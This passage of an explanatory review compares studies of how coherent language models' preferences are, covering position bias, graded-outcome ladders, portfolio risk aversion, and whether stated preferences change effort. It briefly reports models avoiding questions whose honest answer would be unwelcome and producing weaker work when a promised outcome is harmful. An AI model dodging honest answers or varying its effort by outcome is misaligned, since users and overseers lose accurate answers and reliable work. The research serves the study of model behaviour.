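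Part of this trend comes from position bias, the tendency to favour an option because it comes first or second. Wang and colleagues showed each pair once, with the two options in random order. Suppose a model follows a fixed ranking in 60% of pairs and takes the first option in the other 40%. Because the order is random, about half of that 40% go against its ranking, so ε is 0.2 and 16% of triples cycle. Asking the same model about every pair in both orders and averaging the answers would produce no cycles in a large enough sample.

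Some real models have much larger position biases. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had the models choose between work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two equally attractive tasks by 257 to 1. Among the models without strong position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for the Quora questions and only −0.25 for the work tasks. The second correlation, based on 13 models, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

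Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because preferences that depend on the order of the options are also incoherent. That is reasonable for a user who asks a question only once. But if position bias explains most of the trend, more capable models may only be giving both options equal attention, without ranking them any more coherently. On the Quora questions, models that reason before they answer had an average position bias of 94 Elo points, compared with 230 for models that don't.

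### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that more capable models were not clearly more consistent. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, a recession could range from very deep to very mild. They checked these "ladders", partly with GPT-5.5 as a judge, and kept 100.

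Each model then chose between each version of each outcome and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes the strict monotonicity test for a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. There were 3,000 such tests per model. Ajayi and colleagues also checked how often the choices showed a statistically significant trend across the seven versions, which allows for occasional dips.

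| Model | Strict test passed, no reasoning | Strict test passed, reasoning | Significant trend, no reasoning | Significant trend, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
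| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% of the tests, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than their teachers, but this would not explain why Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, did worst. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot and Opus 4.6 and Nemotron a little, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

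When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time. Its failures came from comparisons with the other statements.

These pass rates look low partly because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance q of a dip, the model would pass with probability (1 − q)⁶. GPT-5.4's pass rate of 41.3% would then correspond to a dip in about 14% of steps, and its pass rate of 58.6% with reasoning would correspond to a dip in 8.5%.

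Many of the failures need not be intransitive preferences, although Ajayi and colleagues describe them that way. If a model picks the fourth version over a statement 95% of the time and the fifth version 90% of the time, it fails the strict test even though it prefers both versions to the statement. The preferences form a cycle only if the majority choice reverses, so that the model prefers the fourth version to the statement and the statement to the fifth.

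The test can also be too easy. A model that chooses every version equally often passes, because its rate never falls. Such choices can be rational, since a model might prefer saving a life to any version of a pay rise, but passing this way shows little about whether the model responds to improvements. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were nearly flat and it showed significant trends least often. Reasoning reduced the share of significant trends in every model in the table, so part of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves. Opus 4.6 may have had a further advantage because it wrote the ladders.

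Despite the dips, a version's position on its ladder helped to predict choices. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a curve to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. When they compared a case where the model chose the ladder's version with one where it didn't, the curve gave the first a higher probability 92% of the time. This fell to 66% after they shuffled the versions.

### Choices under risk

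A model can rank outcomes transitively and still violate independence when it chooses between lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also fitted utilities to lotteries and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes.

The average gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank with scale when the lottery was an uncertain event, such as an election, whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself.

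These results suggest that larger models come closer to maximizing expected utility, but any remaining gap is hard to interpret. The fitted utilities depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between lotteries. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still have a gap, because its choices might be more or less reliable than its utilities imply.

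Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied risk in a narrower setting. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. For the open models, they could read the probability of each answer from the model's internal scores.

All 12 models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position bias, the models' preferences rarely formed cycles. When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in at least 95% of cases, compared with 50% for random choices. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%.

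The models did much worse on two other tests. When both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o gave one of the two letters a probability of about 99.5% on average. The other test added a third portfolio with a worse return and worse risk than either of the original two. This should not change the odds between the original two, but GPT-4o's odds changed by a factor of about 5.6, judging by its average score. A change that large could turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 1 to 3, reversing the preference, but odds of 20 to 1 would still favour the same portfolio by around 4 to 1.

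Buchanan and Foster call this second property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which Buchanan and Foster's main tests can't check because those tests never mix prospects.

Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. The estimates of β ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 13% with a standard deviation of 35%. The formula predicts that GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, prefers the first, while GPT-4o Mini, with 0.004, prefers the second. Both sets of preferences are coherent, but a customer who switched between the two models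 would get different investments.

### Whether models act on their preferences

In most of these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences. A choice can mean more when it does, so Wang and colleagues made the models perform the tasks they picked. They stopped the work tasks after 300 tokens (word fragments), but the models weren't told this in advance. The models still had strong preferences. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was typically more than 600 Elo points, and a 600-point gap means the more popular type is chosen about 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

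Picking a task is different from working toward an outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model tries harder when success would bring about something it prefers. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including government policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

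The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

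| Comparison | Side that the percentage refers to | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The second row rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. The last row shows that a promised outcome can affect the quality of the work, at least when the models were probably trained to avoid that outcome.

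Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other situations. The models might also have doubted that a sponsor would pay. Either way, the fitted utilities show as-if rationality with a limited range, since they predict further forced choices very well but not how much effort a model puts in.

### Why the results differ

The studies agree better than their conclusions suggest once one takes account of what each of them varied and how strict its test was.

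| Study | What the model chooses between | What follows from the choice | Treatment of order | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Very different outcomes | Nothing | Both orders, averaged | Cycles below 1% in the largest models |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions or work tasks | The model does the task | Random order, each pair once | Fewer cycles in more capable models |
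| Ajayi and colleagues | Graded versions of an outcome and fixed statements | Nothing | Both orders, averaged | Strict test passed 10% to 80% of the time |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | Nothing | Both orders, corrected | Few cycles, but unstable strength of preference |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Outcomes, then how well to write | A promised outcome | Judges saw both orders | Accurate utilities, no effect on effort |

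Models are more likely to choose inconsistently when the differences between options are small. A model may rank $5,000 above a mug every time but give inconsistent answers when it compares a slightly milder recession with an unrelated statement. Averaging hides some of this inconsistency, while the strict test magnifies it by requiring six steps in a row without a dip. A model can therefore have few cycles and still fail many ladders.

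Noise affects each study differently. Wang and colleagues record one answer per question, so random errors stay in their data. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, so repeating a question with the options in the same order usually adds little information. If the order of the options affects a model's answer to one version of a question but not the next, the rate at which it picks an option can jump between 50% and 100%.

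Experiments with people show how much the strictness of a test matters. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 participants in the UK and Germany choose among lotteries with money prizes. Participants saw each of 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times, without feedback, and could avoid a choice at a small expected cost.

In the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted some ranking of the lotteries, and 40% made choices that fitted expected utility. Both figures were nearly twice as high as in the first round. Across all 75 decisions, only about a quarter of participants made choices that fitted a single ranking, and about a fifth made choices that fitted expected utility.

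One inconsistent choice was enough to fail a participant, so the share of people who failed doesn't show that people are less consistent than a model with cycles in 1% of triples. If everyone had a 3.6% chance of making such a choice at each menu, about 57.5% would get through 15 menus without one. None of these studies gave people and models the same options under the same rules, so they can't show which are more consistent.

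The participants became more consistent even though they had no criterion for success and no one to copy, perhaps because they worked out what they wanted as they went along. Those who improved did better on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't. Language models can't learn this way when each question starts a new conversation, as in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. Reasoning before each answer may partly make up for this, but the model still can't remember its earlier choices.

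### What similarity between models shows

Different models often have similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' fitted utilities resembled one another more than smaller models' did. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the median correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for the occupational sectors that the work tasks came from. Some pairs of models had almost unrelated preferences over sectors. Models tended to have preferences similar to those of other models of about the same strength.

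Any model that understands the options will probably rank $5,000 above a mug, so agreement on choices like this needs no special explanation. Agreement on less obvious preferences has at least four possible causes.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared training data | Models agree before any training on feedback | Models from several developers before that training |
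| Similar post-training | Agreement grows during training on feedback | The same models before and after it |
| Copying | Students resemble their own teachers most | Students of different teachers, with the rest of their training held fixed |
| Selection by developers | Released models are more alike than rejected ones | Released models and the candidates that developers discarded |

Mazeika and colleagues suspect shared pre-training data, the large body of text a model learns from before developers train it to be an assistant (post-training). They did not test this. Wang and colleagues had no access to models from before post-training, so they couldn't separate the first two causes either.

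Ajayi and colleagues did test one such model, the base version of GLM-4.5. It passed the strict test only 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. This gap may not mean that post-training created the consistency, because the two figures are hard to compare. They scored the base model from its answer probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip would make it fail. On the more lenient test, the base model showed a significant trend in 87.4% of cases and the finished model in 79.1%.

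Post-training can change what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained the same model toward two levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both. Developers who use similar feedback could therefore produce models with similar preferences, although these experiments don't show that this is why existing models agree.

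Wang and colleagues doubt that developers intended some of the shared preferences. Models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. Developers have little reason to reward or select for this preference, since many customers want help with tedious work. It could still be a side effect of selection for something else, like the unscored behaviour of the model that learned to answer as Alice.

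The most informative experiment would separate the effects of pre-training data and feedback. A developer could train four models, one for each combination of two pre-training datasets and two kinds of feedback. If the data matter more, models that share data will have more similar preferences than models that share feedback. Training a student from each model would also test whether students copy their teachers' preferences, particularly if the teachers had arbitrary preferences that nothing else in the students' training would encourage.

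None of these comparisons would show whether the shared preferences are consistent. Researchers usually compare models by their fitted scores, which would hide a cycle even if every model shared it. To find such a cycle, they would have to check whether the same three options form a cycle in different models. Random errors should mostly produce cycles among different options in each model, so a cycle that recurs across models would suggest a common source.
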